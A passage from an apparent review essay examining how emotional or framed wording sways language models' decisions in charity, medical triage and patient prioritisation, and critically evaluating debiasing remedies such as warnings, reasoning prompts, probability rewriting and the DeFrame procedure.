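Kogut and Ritov's scenario is a better test of neglect because the treatment costs the same ($500,000 in the version Majumder and colleagues used) whether it saves one child or eight. Giving the same amount in both cases therefore does seem to ignore the additional lives saved. Raiyan's version leaves out the total cost, and treating eight children presumably costs more than treating one.

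Raiyan came closer to testing a real allocation by asking models to divide $5 among Rokia, a general fund for the food crisis and themselves. On average, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28. A dollar for the fund should help about as much as a dollar for Rokia, so the gap is stronger evidence of a preference for the named child. However, the prompt listed Rokia first, and order alone can influence a model's choice.

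### A possible mechanism

With each donation in the eight-child experiment, the model also rated statements about distress, such as feeling upset, and empathy, such as feeling compassion. In Raiyan's analysis, the distress ratings accounted for 27% of the effect of identification on giving, and the empathy ratings for 6%. This resembles an explanation of the human effect in which distress drives generosity. But the answer form put the donation first, so the ratings could be a justification of the gift rather than a sign of its cause.

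Raiyan also cites 2026 research in which Anthropic found internal representations of emotions such as fear and distress in a language model and showed that they influence its behaviour. Emotional stories might affect decisions through such representations, but the Anthropic research did not test charitable giving, and Raiyan did not examine the models' internal representations.

### Anxious patients and dismissive referrals

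Emotional wording can affect the severity rating a model gives a medical case. Omar, Naffaa and colleagues tested this in *AI-assisted rheumatology triage changes with referral framing*, using referrals to rheumatologists, who treat conditions such as arthritis and lupus. Physicians wrote 30 cases, and the researchers used three rephrased versions of each. Five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered more than 200,000 prompts. The researchers varied nine kinds of cue in the referral notes, patient descriptions and demographic details.

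When the description presented the patient as anxious, models attributed the symptoms to psychological causes in 13.1% of answers, compared with 4.5% at baseline. In a clinic, this might lead them to mistake physical illness for psychological illness more often. A dismissive remark from the referring clinician made the models' urgency ratings less accurate, mainly by lowering them. Race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and language barriers had no detectable effect, although the researchers had expected demographic cues to matter most.

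Both cues that mattered carry some information besides tone. Anxiety can cause physical symptoms, so a mention of it may make a psychological explanation slightly more likely. The referring clinician has usually seen the patient, so even a dismissive opinion is some evidence. But such an opinion moved the models' answers further from the specialists' answers, so the models probably gave it too much weight. A hospital that uses a model to check referrals gains little if the model mostly repeats the referring clinician's view.

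### Emergency triage with one added sentence

*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on 220 records of real emergency visits. The model scored each patient on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Zhang then added a favourable or unfavourable sentence on one of 32 topics. In one pair, the patient either feels safe at home or is afraid of a partner.

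For about three-quarters of the topics, the favourable and unfavourable sentences led to different average scores. On some topics, both sentences moved the score in the same direction. Zhang concludes that the model was reacting to certain words regardless of their meaning. If so, a note that a patient has no history of mental illness could affect the score the same way as a note that the patient has one.

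However, Zhang compared both versions with a record that had no added sentence. Any extra sentence might have moved the score, whatever its topic. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length, like the neutral passages Chun and Elkins used, would show whether the topic mattered.

Some of the unfavourable sentences contain information that a triage nurse could use. A patient discharged from hospital within the past two weeks may be at higher risk, and a patient who fears a violent partner may need protection, so a higher urgency score would be reasonable in such cases. The effect of a sentence and its opposite on the same topic is therefore a better sign of a problem than the number of topics that changed the score, but even that result comes from one small model from 2024.

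### Patient messages in a different style

Medical Economics' *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* reports on a 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology study in which researchers altered the style of patient messages across more than 6,700 clinical scenarios. After changes such as typos, extra spaces and dramatic language, four models, including GPT-4, were 7% to 9% more likely to recommend self-care instead of medical care. Colourful or uncertain language had the largest effect.

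*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, compared models with people. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to rewrite 100 patient messages in two styles. One made the patient sound unsure, with words such as "maybe" and "kind of", and the other made the patient sound more expressive, with exclamations such as "wow". GPT-4, two Llama 3 models, the medical model Palmyra-Med and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient should manage at home, come in, or receive resources such as tests.

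Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that changing the style affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information, which measures how well the answer to the original message predicts the answer to the rewritten one. But mutual information also depends on how much the answers vary, and the models' answers varied little because the models recommended extra resources for nearly everyone and self-care for almost nobody.

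Suppose a model orders tests for 99% of patients and changes none of its answers after the rewrite. The mutual information between its answers before and after is only 0.08 bits, because its answers barely vary from patient to patient. If students order tests for half of the patients and change 10% of their answers, they score 0.53 bits. This measure makes the students look more consistent than the model, even though only the students changed any answers.

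Counting the changed answers would have been a fairer comparison. Gourabathina and colleagues did this in another experiment, which replaced the original case descriptions with AI-written conversations and summaries, and the students changed their answers more than the models did. The evidence that style affects models more than people is therefore weak. The earlier study's shift towards self-care is more worrying because it could put patients at risk. But hedging can be informative. "I think I might have chest pain" is a less definite report than "I have chest pain", and software that adds such words may change how serious the symptom sounds.

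### Loaded words in a choice between two patients

Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5 which of two patients should have priority for treatment. Each model divided 100% of its preference between them. Treatment had an 85% chance of success for Person A and either an 82.5% or a 78.75% chance for Person B. Success would bring either patient about 20 quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health, so Person A's expected benefit was 0.5 or 1.25 QALYs greater.

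After the model answered, a second message repeated the question and added social information. In the neutral version, for example, Person B had a lower-income background. The moralised version described Person A as privileged and Person B as disadvantaged. The instructions were to focus recommendations on relevant clinical considerations, so neither version should have changed the answer much.

GPT-5-mini moved its preference to Person B in nearly every run with moralised wording. GPT-5.2 did so about twice as often when the wording about wealth was moralised as when it was neutral. All four models moved further towards Person B with moralised wording about race. Wording made little difference for the information that Person B cared for a family member, perhaps because even the neutral version gave the models a strong reason to help.

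These shifts shrank as the clinical difference between the patients grew. Models shifted more at a difference of 0.5 QALYs than at 1.25, and social information had no meaningful effect at 5. With a 5-QALY difference, Person B's chance of success is 60%, so choosing Person B would mean giving up a clear medical advantage.

The earlier conversation also contributed to the shifts in answers. If someone repeats a question and adds a fact, the fact is probably meant to matter. When Gibson and colleagues presented the neutral social information in a fresh conversation, without the models' earlier answers, most models' answers shifted much less, although those of DeepSeek V4 Flash often shifted more. They tested moralised wording only as a follow-up message. The words "privileged" and "disadvantaged" could also hint at which answer the user wants, so the effect may be partly obedience.

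### Vivid options in the FRAGILE benchmark

*Framing Matters* introduces FRAGILE, a benchmark of 24,070 decisions in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. One of its tests makes an option more vivid, for example by changing "censor the post" to "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The researchers first identified which option a model preferred, then made the other one more vivid to see whether the model would switch.

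They also measured how often an ordinary paraphrase changed the choice. Without this comparison, the effect of vivid wording would look substantial.

| Model | Choices changed by vivid wording | Choices changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.6% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.0% | 14.0% |

Vivid wording changed choices no more often than a paraphrase did. However, it caused more changes in which the answer's probability shifted a lot, so it may have had an effect that the overall rate doesn't show. Vivid wording changed 7.3% of choices in GPT-4o-mini and 15.8% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but there is no paraphrase rate for those models.

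The legal decisions that looked unstable in this benchmark changed mainly for another reason, which is that some stories were rewritten to emphasise particular values. These rewrites changed 40% to 49% of the decisions, compared with 19% to 25% for paraphrases. Such rewriting can change the substance of a case. In the benchmark's example, a post with "harmful ideology" becomes one with "a contested idea raising an open debate".

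The largest effect in triage came from describing one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term. This wording changed 55% to 79% of the three main models' choices, compared with 13% to 42% for paraphrases. Triage is supposed to assess urgency, so a model has good reason to treat "right now" as relevant.

### How much discretion the task leaves

The results conflict less if tone matters mainly when the rules and facts don't determine the answer. A minimum credit score decides a loan application regardless of what the applicant has suffered, but no comparable rule determines how much of $5 to give to a hungry child, so a slight change in tone can affect the amount.

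| Task | What settles the answer | Effect of emotional or loaded wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, grades and triage (Chun and Elkins) | Mostly stated thresholds | −0.1 points in approvals |
| Immigration (Chun and Elkins) | Legal rules, some with exceptions | +0.8 points |
| Assignment with "substantial progress" (Chun and Elkins) | A vague standard | +8.2 points, interval −1.5 to +17.9 |
| Rheumatology referrals (Omar and colleagues) | Specialist judgement | Psychological explanations rose from 4.5% to 13.1% |
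| Priority between two patients (Gibson and colleagues) | A small clinical difference | GPT-5-mini switched in nearly every run |
| Charitable gifts (Raiyan) | No stated rule | d = 0.22 overall, from −0.85 to 1.56 by model |
| Vivid options (*Framing Matters*) | Mostly judgement | No more changes than a paraphrase |

The last row does not fit well, because vivid wording had little effect on moral dilemmas even though they leave plenty of room for judgement. Room for judgement may allow an effect without guaranteeing one. The vivid rewrites were also only a few words long and included no one begging for help.

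Gibson and colleagues provide the best support for the explanation, because they kept the task the same and changed how clearly the facts favoured one patient. Comparisons between the other studies are weaker evidence because the models, the texts and the amount of relevant information in the added wording all differed.

Even if the explanation is right, a clear rule could produce steady decisions in two ways. It might stop the story from influencing the model at all. Or the story might push the model as hard as ever, but too weakly to overcome the rule. A common formula for the probability of approval shows how the second possibility works:

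P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(f + t))

Here f is how strongly the facts and rules favour approval, and t is how much the story adds to that. If t is 0.5 and f is 0, the case is balanced and the story raises the chance of approval from 50% to 62%. If f is −6, because the rule clearly requires a denial, the same story raises the chance from 0.25% to 0.41%, a change that almost no experiment would detect.

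Whether rules stop the influence of emotional tone or only outweigh it matters when a case is borderline or a rule is vague. A lender could rely on rules that stop the influence even in difficult cases, but if rules only outweigh it, the bias would return whenever the facts were finely balanced. Chun and Elkins's borderline medical case gives slight evidence that rules stop the influence, but the result was too imprecise to settle the question.

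### One story with increasingly strict rules

A single experiment could test the explanation by keeping the story and the applicant the same while making the rules stricter. For example, a model could assess a loan application with a story of bereavement that has no bearing on repayment, or with a neutral passage of the same length. The instructions would change in five steps:

1. Decide whether to make the loan.
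2. Consider the applicant's credit history, income and debts.
3. Approve applicants with a good credit history and manageable debts.
4. Require a credit score of 680, but allow exceptions for strong applications.
5. Require a credit score of 680, with no exceptions.

No step would tell the model to ignore the story, since that would also test obedience. For the first four steps, the tester should choose applicants whom the model approves about half the time with the neutral passage, so that the story has room to change the decision. Changing the credit score would serve as a positive control, and repeating prompts would measure how often the model's answers to the same prompt differ. The test would need roughly 610 independent cases per condition to detect a rise from 50% to 58%, about the size of the shift in the "substantial progress" case.

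If discretion explains the conflict between the studies, the story's effect should shrink with each step. If the effect stayed the same through the first four steps and vanished at the fifth, that would suggest that the story influences the answer until a rule fixes it. If the story had no effect even at the first step, discretion could not explain the conflict, and the extra information in the studies' emotional texts would be the more likely cause.

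## Why telling a model to ignore a bias fails or overcorrects

The simplest remedy for a presentation bias is a debiasing instruction, which is prompt text that tells the model about the bias or to ignore it. It takes almost no effort to add and can be used with any model. But Zhang and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore the frame helped less than stating both probabilities. In other studies, such instructions had no effect, made the bias worse, or stopped the model from using information it needed.

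### Three ways a correction can go wrong

Suppose a model rates the urgency of hospital referrals from 0 to 100. With a neutral note from the referring doctor, it scores a mild case 40 and a severe case 70. With a dismissive note, it scores each case ten points lower. The hospital then adds a warning to ignore the doctor's tone. The invented figures below show three ways the warning could fail.

| Result | Mild case: neutral, dismissive | Severe case: neutral, dismissive | Effect of tone | Effect of severity |
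|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 40, 30 | 70, 60 | −10 | 30 |
| Too little correction | 40, 33 | 70, 63 | −7 | 30 |
| Reversal | 40, 45 | 70, 75 | +5 | 30 |
| Loss of sensitivity | 50, 50 | 55, 55 | 0 | 5 |

If the correction is too weak, patients whose notes are dismissive still get lower ratings. If it reverses the bias, they get higher ratings than they should. If the model loses sensitivity, tone no longer affects the ratings, but severity hardly does either. The model might have ignored the doctor's description of swollen joints along with the doctor's attitude. Overcorrection covers both reversal and loss of sensitivity.

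A tester who measured only the effect of tone would give a perfect score to the model that had lost its sensitivity and could no longer pick out the severe cases. A test of a warning therefore also needs cases in which a relevant fact changes, like the positive controls in Chun and Elkins's experiments.

### General warnings against bias

Researchers first clearly documented overcorrection in work on social stereotypes. *Evaluating and Mitigating Social Bias for Large Language Models in Open-ended Settings* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o on questions that come in two versions. In one, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. There isn't enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. The other version adds that the grandson was struggling with the app, which makes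 him the right answer.

The researchers then tried self-debiasing, in which the prompt asks the model to remove bias from its own answer. On multiple-choice questions about age where the text didn't give the answer, this cut GPT-4o's bias score from 0.308 to 0. But on age questions where the text did give the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 57.2%. The models often replied "unknown" to questions that the text answered. Earlier work had mostly tested such prompts on questions where "unknown" is always right, so this drop in accuracy didn't show up.

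Self-debiasing also pushed some scores past zero. For questions with a stated answer, the bias score is:

Bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

On questions about physical appearance, GPT-4o's score went from 0.006 to −0.185, which means the share of its definite answers that fit the stereotype fell from about 50% to 41%. The model probably avoided the stated answer more often when it fit a stereotype than when it went against one. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the experiment is still a clear example of a warning that removes one error and creates two others.

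In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a general warning on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, using the kinds of bias that Malberg and colleagues had collected. In one scenario, a manager estimates a product's chance of success after reading about a competitor's recent success or failure. The warning, which didn't name any bias, told the model to think carefully, evaluate all options fairly and rely "only on the objective facts and expected outcomes".

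The columns headed "Biased" and "Neutral" both give accuracy, so higher figures are better. "Biased" means the prompt had no warning, and "Neutral" means it had one. An answer counts as accurate if it matches the model's answer to a control version without the biasing detail.

| Bias | Accuracy without the warning | Accuracy with the warning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group bias (favouring one's own group) | 44.7% | 51.7% | +7.0 |
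| Framing effect | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Negativity bias (giving bad news too much weight) | 30.8% | 19.2% | −11.6 |
| Disposition effect (selling investments that have gained and keeping those that have lost) | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

Across all 30 biases of this type, the warning lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. The 6.6-point gain on framing is modest, since three-quarters of the answers still failed to match the control. It is also uncertain. If each figure is based on about 300 answers, as the sampling plan suggests, the gain is only about twice its standard error. It was also one of the five largest gains among the 30 biases, so some of it may be luck. The 21-point drop for hyperbolic discounting is too large to dismiss as luck.

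But a drop in this kind of accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more bias. Suppose a model puts a product's chance of success at 60% in the control version and 70% after reading about a competitor's success. When the warning is added to the second version, the model answers 50%, because the call for careful thought makes it more cautious about everything. The score counts 50% as an error. Yet if the model would also answer 50% to a control version with the warning, the competitor's success no longer affects its answer. The published examples add the warning only to the version with the biasing detail, so the scores can't distinguish stronger bias from a general change in the answers.

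The warning appeared to work much better against models' preference for the first option in a list. A score for how little answers depended on position improved by 40.5 points. But the prompts with the warning also listed the options in shuffled order. If shuffling moved the option it would choose down the list, a model that chose by content would pick the first option less often even without the warning, so the shuffling could explain much of the improvement.

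### Teaching a model about a bias

A more specific approach is to explain the bias to the model. Raiyan tried this with the identifiable victim effect, using the same 16 models and the same $5 as in the other donation experiments. Before the donation question, half of the prompts included a short lesson on how people react more strongly to specific people with problems than to statistics. Its example was "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas and for whom people sent more than $700,000.

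The models could already define the effect in 94.5% of replies, although the question named it. After the lesson, gifts to a named child barely changed (by $0.001), but gifts in response to statistics fell by $0.18, so the gap in favour of the named child grew from $0.36 to $0.54.

Raiyan describes this as a close replication of a human result, but the lesson reduced different donations in people and in models. In the 2007 study by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, people who had the lesson gave less to the named child and no more in response to statistics, which narrowed the gap between the two. The lesson also made the models less generous, but they gave less in response to statistics, which widened the gap.

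Raiyan's summary table shows the lesson reducing the effect from a Cohen's d of 0.35 to 0.19, but in the detailed results the effect grew. Gifts typically varied by about $1, so the gap corresponds to a d of roughly 0.36 before the lesson and 0.54 after it. The 0.19 figure instead matches the drop in gifts in response to statistics. The table also lists 0.51 as the starting effect for the arithmetic exercise, but in the detailed results 0.51 is the difference between gifts to the named child after the feelings task and after the arithmetic.

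Other results in the same paper make the widening less certain. A later experiment used an almost identical lesson and found an effect of 0.35, about the same as the $0.36 gap found here without a lesson. In the experiment on reasoning prompts, which used the same basic question, the gap without a lesson was only $0.17. The difference between those two baseline gaps is as large as the lesson's apparent effect. The reported p-value of .004 was also calculated as if all 3,798 answers were independent, although they came from 16 models answering similar prompts many times. The paper therefore gives good evidence that the lesson failed to remove the bias, but weaker evidence that it made the bias worse.

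The lesson also contained no instruction to correct anything. It described how people behave, and the prompt still included the instruction to answer "as a person would", so a model that imitated this behaviour would have been following its instructions.

Raiyan tested something closer to a real debiasing instruction in the later experiment. One version of the text described the human pattern as irrational and instructed the model to be "consistent and rational" and give where the money would do the most good. The effect was 0.27 with this text, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 with two texts that only described the bias, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the model still had the instruction to answer as a person would, which conflicted with the instruction to be rational. Each prompt also contained only one appeal, so the model couldn't see its answers to the other appeals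 and couldn't easily be consistent with them.

After the lesson, one model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave less to the named child (d = 0.59) without giving less in response to statistics, which Raiyan calls genuine correction. In the first donation experiment, however, the same model had already given slightly less to the named child than in response to statistics. If it started from the same point here, the lesson widened that gap, which would be an overcorrection.

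Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models an explicit request to avoid a bias, and the result was worse. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on classic questions from psychology. One question has two scenarios:

- The model has received $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000.
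- The model has received $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

Both scenarios offer the same final amounts: $1,500 for certain, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure gain in the first and gamble in the second. The researchers classed that pattern as human-like, and taking the sure option both times as rational.

They then gave the models a summary of prospect theory, which included the tendency to overweight outcomes that are certain, and told them to avoid the mistakes it described. On three questions about prospect theory, rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points and human-like answers rose by about 20. The comparison prompt already included an instruction to act as a rational investor, so these figures show the effect of adding the summary.

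The remaining 9 points went to answers that were neither rational nor human-like. Some of these may have been overcorrections. A model trying not to overweight certainty might reject the sure option in both scenarios, which the researchers would not count as rational even though it is consistent. This is a guess, because they did not report how the extra answers were divided among the questions. The comparison also used only three questions, too few to show how a summary like this would affect other decisions.

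### Giving the model a role or a way to reason

The rational-investor role helped a little by itself. A single sentence asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. Averaged over the twelve models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 points on questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on questions about beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The second gain was only weakly significant. Even the first is small, given that the larger models gave human-like answers to many of the preference questions more than half the time. A role can also make a bias worse. Telling the models to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers about preferences by 3.9 points.

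Bini and colleagues suggest that the role worked by making models more confident and analytical. The rational role raised the share of answers that the models labelled analytical rather than intuitive by 11.4 points. The role's effect almost disappeared when the analysis controlled for these labels and for stated confidence. But the models gave each choice before labelling it, so the label could be a justification of the choice.

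The same answer format may have undermined the most detailed instruction in the study, which was to list every possible level of wealth, calculate the utility of each, weight it by its probability and add up the results. These steps calculate expected utility, so a model that followed them should have answered rationally. Instead, rational answers fell by about 10 points compared with the role alone. The standard error was more than 7 points, so the result is compatible with a moderate harm, no effect or a small benefit. If the researchers kept their usual format, the model had to choose before explaining and keep the explanation under 50 words, so it could not write out the steps before choosing.

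Raiyan's experiment on reasoning prompts gives a clearer comparison, with 8,238 answers. It added one of three reasoning instructions to the donation question, or none:

| What the prompt asked the model to think about | Named child | Statistics | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning instruction | $3.00 | $2.83 | 0.15 |
| Step by step: the situation, the gift's impact, how many people it could help and the most effective use of money | $3.26 | $2.84 | 0.41 |
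| Step by step: the victims' feelings, daily lives and suffering | $3.51 | $3.22 | 0.28 |
| Step by step: lives saved per dollar, cost-effectiveness and total welfare | $3.15 | $3.23 | −0.05 |

The standard step-by-step prompt nearly tripled the effect, and only the prompt about cost-effectiveness removed it. That prompt worked mainly by increasing gifts in response to statistics, which rose by 40 cents, while gifts to the named child rose by 15 cents. Unlike the lesson, it therefore did not make the models less generous on average.

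The standard prompt was not entirely neutral, because it already included text about how many people a gift could help and how to use money effectively. Its content therefore overlapped with the other prompt's, yet the two had opposite effects on the bias. A developer could not safely assume that a new prompt with similar wording would work like either of them.

Raiyan attributes the increase to a chain of emotional justifications, in which each sentence the model writes about the child strengthens the sympathy in the next, and the accumulated sympathy raises the donation. Raiyan acknowledges that nobody has checked this against the models' written reasoning. Another problem is that the answer form asked for the donation first and the reasoning last. Unless a model reasoned before filling in the form, as some reasoning models do, it had written no emotional sentences when it chose the amount.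 The instruction's wording may instead have changed the donation directly.

Individual models also differed widely from the averages. With the standard prompt, the instruction-tuned Llama 3 70B had a d of 6.37, which is inflated because the model gave the named child $5 practically every time. Under the same prompt, GPT-OSS-20B strongly favoured the statistical victims, with a d of −1.10, and IBM's Granite 3.3 8B gave the same amount to both. An average near zero, like the one for cost-effectiveness, could therefore combine models that still favour the named child with others that have reversed the bias.

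### Possible explanations

Naming a bias might encourage it by bringing it to the model's attention. The most direct evidence comes from the earlier test of a single model, gpt-oss-120B, which showed a large framing effect only when the prompt named the effect. The increase in human-like answers after the summary of prospect theory also fits this explanation.

But the summary also added about 200 words to the prompt, and Bini and colleagues attribute the harm to information overload. They point to another of their experiments, in which models forecast the next values of a random series from a chart. Three large models made more biased forecasts when the researchers told them what kind of process had generated the series. This shows that accurate information can make a model's answers worse, but the description was only about a sentence long, so the result is weak evidence that the amount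 of information was the problem. None of these studies compared the summary of prospect theory with an unrelated passage of the same length, which would separate the two explanations. Naming a bias also can't explain the losses in CogBias, where the warning did not name one.

Raiyan proposes instead that models store knowledge about a bias separately from whatever determines their choice, so the knowledge never corrects the choice. This is conjecture and only partly fits the results, because the lesson did change the gifts given in response to statistics, even though it didn't correct the bias. A simpler explanation is that the models were told to answer as a person would, so they showed the bias despite knowing about it. A fairer test would drop that instruction and clearly ask the models to treat both kinds of victim alike.

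Huang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of how guidance affects a model internally. They gave Llama and Qwen guidance that either encouraged or discouraged a mental shortcut, and trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity. For biases in judgement, the classifiers identified which guidance the model had received with 99.8% accuracy on average. The guidance clearly changes the internal activity, but that change doesn't necessarily affect the answer, which is one reason the researchers also tried steering the activity directly.

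A third possibility is that the model can't detect how far the wording has moved its answer. Suppose a loss frame lowers a model's support for one treatment by 20 points and has no effect on its support for another. Adding 10 points to both answers corrects the average but leaves the first answer 10 points too low and the second 10 points too high. Making recommendations bolder whenever a prompt uses a loss frame could also spoil those that the frame had not changed, which were about two-thirds of the recommendations in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark.

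None of these studies tested this idea by telling a model the size of its shift. Bini and colleagues' results suggest that it can't be the whole explanation, because their prompts showed the models both scenarios together. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro could have compared the final amounts in the $1,000 and $2,000 scenarios, but they always gave the human-like pattern, while Llama 3 70B always gave the rational one. The prompt told the models to treat the scenarios as completely separate, which may have discouraged the comparison.

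The best-supported explanation is that a blanket warning suppresses a cue whether or not it is valid. Liu and colleagues tested this most directly, because their questions with stated answers show when a model should use what it has read about a person. Huang and colleagues suggest the same cause for the losses in their study. For instance, preferring money now can be sensible if a later payment is uncertain, and a warning to be objective might make a model disregard that reason too. But they did not test whether the models had been using valid reasons before the warning.

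If the problem with the blanket warning is that it applies to every question, limiting it to questions without a stated answer should help. Liu and colleagues had the model first decide whether the text stated the answer, and avoid stereotypes only if it did not. On multiple-choice age questions with a stated answer, GPT-4o's accuracy was 99.4% with this prompt and 57.2% with self-debiasing. This supports the explanation, although the new prompt also included worked examples, which could have raised accuracy for other reasons. The benefit also depended on the model and the answer format. When GPT-3.5 had to write short answers to the same kind of question, its accuracy was 90.6% with no debiasing, 85.2% with the blanket warning and 60.6% with the new prompt.

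## Whether changing the input or the procedure works better

Developers who can't rely on a warning can rewrite the text before the model reads it, add steps between the question and the answer, or adjust the model's internal activity. Rewriting has produced the clearest results so far, although it suits only some kinds of risk.

### Showing both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' rewrite, probability canonicalization, replaces the user's statement of the odds with a standard sentence that gives both the chance of success and the chance of failure. For the startup investment, slightly shortened, the prompts look like this:

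| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Gain wording | I may put $8,000 of my $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. There is a 60% chance of a positive outcome. What should I do? |
| Loss wording | I may put $8,000 of my $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. There is a 40% chance that the outcome will not be positive. What should I do? |
| Either one, after rewriting | I may put $8,000 of my $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The probability of a positive outcome is 60%; the probability of no positive outcome is 40%. What should I do? |

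Zhang and colleagues compared this with frame-robust prompting, which leaves the user's wording alone and puts an instruction in front of it. The instruction tells the model to identify both probabilities before advising, to base its advice on them rather than on positive or negative phrasing, and to name any missing information. The researchers tested both methods on 32 conversational scenarios at four probabilities, with three runs each on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each row below covers 1,152 pairs of answers.

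| Condition | Category change | Direct reversal | Risk shift | Average difference in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.20% | 0.52% | 0.363 | 0.477 |
| Instruction | 22.83% | 1.56% | 0.154 | 0.400 |
| Rewritten odds | 6.68% | 0.35% | −0.010 | 0.145 |

With rewritten odds, the advice changed 6.68% of the time, about as often as when the researchers sent an identical prompt twice (7.12%). We should expect this, because the rewrite turns both wordings into the same text, so the remaining changes are noise. The result therefore doesn't show that the models became less sensitive to framing. Removing the difference in wording may still be enough for a company that wants steady advice.

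However, the standard sentence mentions success first, which is itself a choice of wording. A version that began with the chance of failure might lead to more cautious advice for everyone. Zhang and colleagues did not compare the two orders.

The instruction may have had a smaller effect because this answer form also put the recommendation before the explanation, so the model could not write down the two probabilities first. The instruction also left the original frame in the prompt, where it could still influence the answer.

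Zhang and colleagues did not test whether either remedy improves the advice, and they point out that a model's advice can be stable but inappropriate.

Rewriting takes almost no work when software already stores the probability as a number. With free text, a program or a second model has to find the odds and identify which event they describe. A mistake there could do more harm than the framing effect. If the rewriter misread "a 20% chance that it won't work" as a 20% chance of success, the model would give advice based on a 20% success rate instead of 80%. Rewriting also removes any useful hint in the doctor's choice of words.

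### Risks with more than two outcomes

The rewrite is simple because the probabilities of success and failure add up to 100%. Software can turn a 60% chance of success into a 40% chance of failure by subtraction, which requires no knowledge of medicine or startups.

Suppose an operation leaves 60% of patients fully recovered, 25% partly recovered and 15% worse off. A message that mentions only the 60% implies a 40% chance of not recovering fully. That figure is correct, but it combines patients who partly recover with patients who are harmed. Subtraction can't separate the two groups, so software would need the original data.

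A standard form for such cases would have to cover several things:

- every outcome, in a fixed order, with how good or bad it is
- the period the figures refer to, such as one year or five
- the odds without the treatment
- side effects that can occur together, whose probabilities don't add up to 100%
- ranges, so that a 20% to 60% chance of success also appears as a 40% to 80% chance of failure

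Models and people attach different numbers to words like "unlikely", so asking the user for a figure would be safer than inventing one.

This fuller form could improve decisions as well as make them consistent, because it adds facts that the advice should depend on. For example, if the startup prompt stated the possible payoffs, a model could compare the average return with the cost. But a tester would then have to separate the benefit of the new facts from that of the standard wording.

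### Answering, reversing the question and revising

Some wordings have no number to convert. For these, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, had the model consider the opposite wording before it settled on an answer. They designed the method for social stereotypes. In one of their examples, a man and a woman are the last people left at a party, and the question is who was acting irrationally. The text doesn't reveal the answer. The procedure has four steps:

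1. The model answers the question as written.
2. It replaces the judgemental phrase with its opposite, so that the question becomes who was acting calmly and reasonably.
3. It writes a short guideline for answering both questions consistently. The prompt says that traits such as gender, race and age must never affect the answer, and that "cannot determine" is a safe reply when evidence is missing.
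4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and revises it if necessary.

Lim and colleagues tested eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. They measured framing disparity, the difference between a model's bias scores under positive and negative wording. On questions like the one about the party, the method cut this disparity by 92% on average and the bias score by 93%.

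However, the researchers tested DeFrame only on questions whose text didn't state the answer, so "unknown" was always right. A model that replied "cannot determine" to everything would have scored perfectly, and the guideline recommends that reply when evidence is missing. Liu and colleagues found that a blanket warning against bias sharply lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions whose text did state the answer. DeFrame needs to be tested on such questions before anyone can say it improves judgement.

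The researchers also added the steps one at a time. The figures below show the size of the framing disparity for Llama-3.1-8B, where 0 is ideal.

| Steps after the first answer | Disability | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Revision | 2.1 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| Guideline and revision | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Opposite wording, guideline and revision | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

For disability and race, just asking the model to check its answer for bias produced most of the improvement. Adding the opposite wording made a clear difference only for disability.

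Another test uses questions closer to the decisions that institutions make, such as whether an insurer should approve a claim or whether it should reject the same claim. Lim and colleagues compared the log-odds of a favourable decision for women and men, then measured how much that gap changed with the wording. With DeFrame, the change shrank in five models and grew in three. Its average size fell from 0.168 to 0.075, but most of that drop came from one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Without it, the average fell only from 0.080 to 0.070. When the odds are about even, 0.07 corresponds to a difference of less than 2 percentage points, so most of these models had little disparity to remove.

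This measure also does not capture whether the decision itself is stable. A model could accept every claim when asked about approval and turn down every claim when asked about rejection, and its framing disparity would still be zero as long as it treated women and men alike.

DeFrame requires four model calls per question instead of one, which makes it slower and more expensive. For a simple risk, reversing the question would mainly add that a 60% chance of success is a 40% chance of failure. Rewriting the prompt provides this in one sentence.

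### Comparing cases side by side

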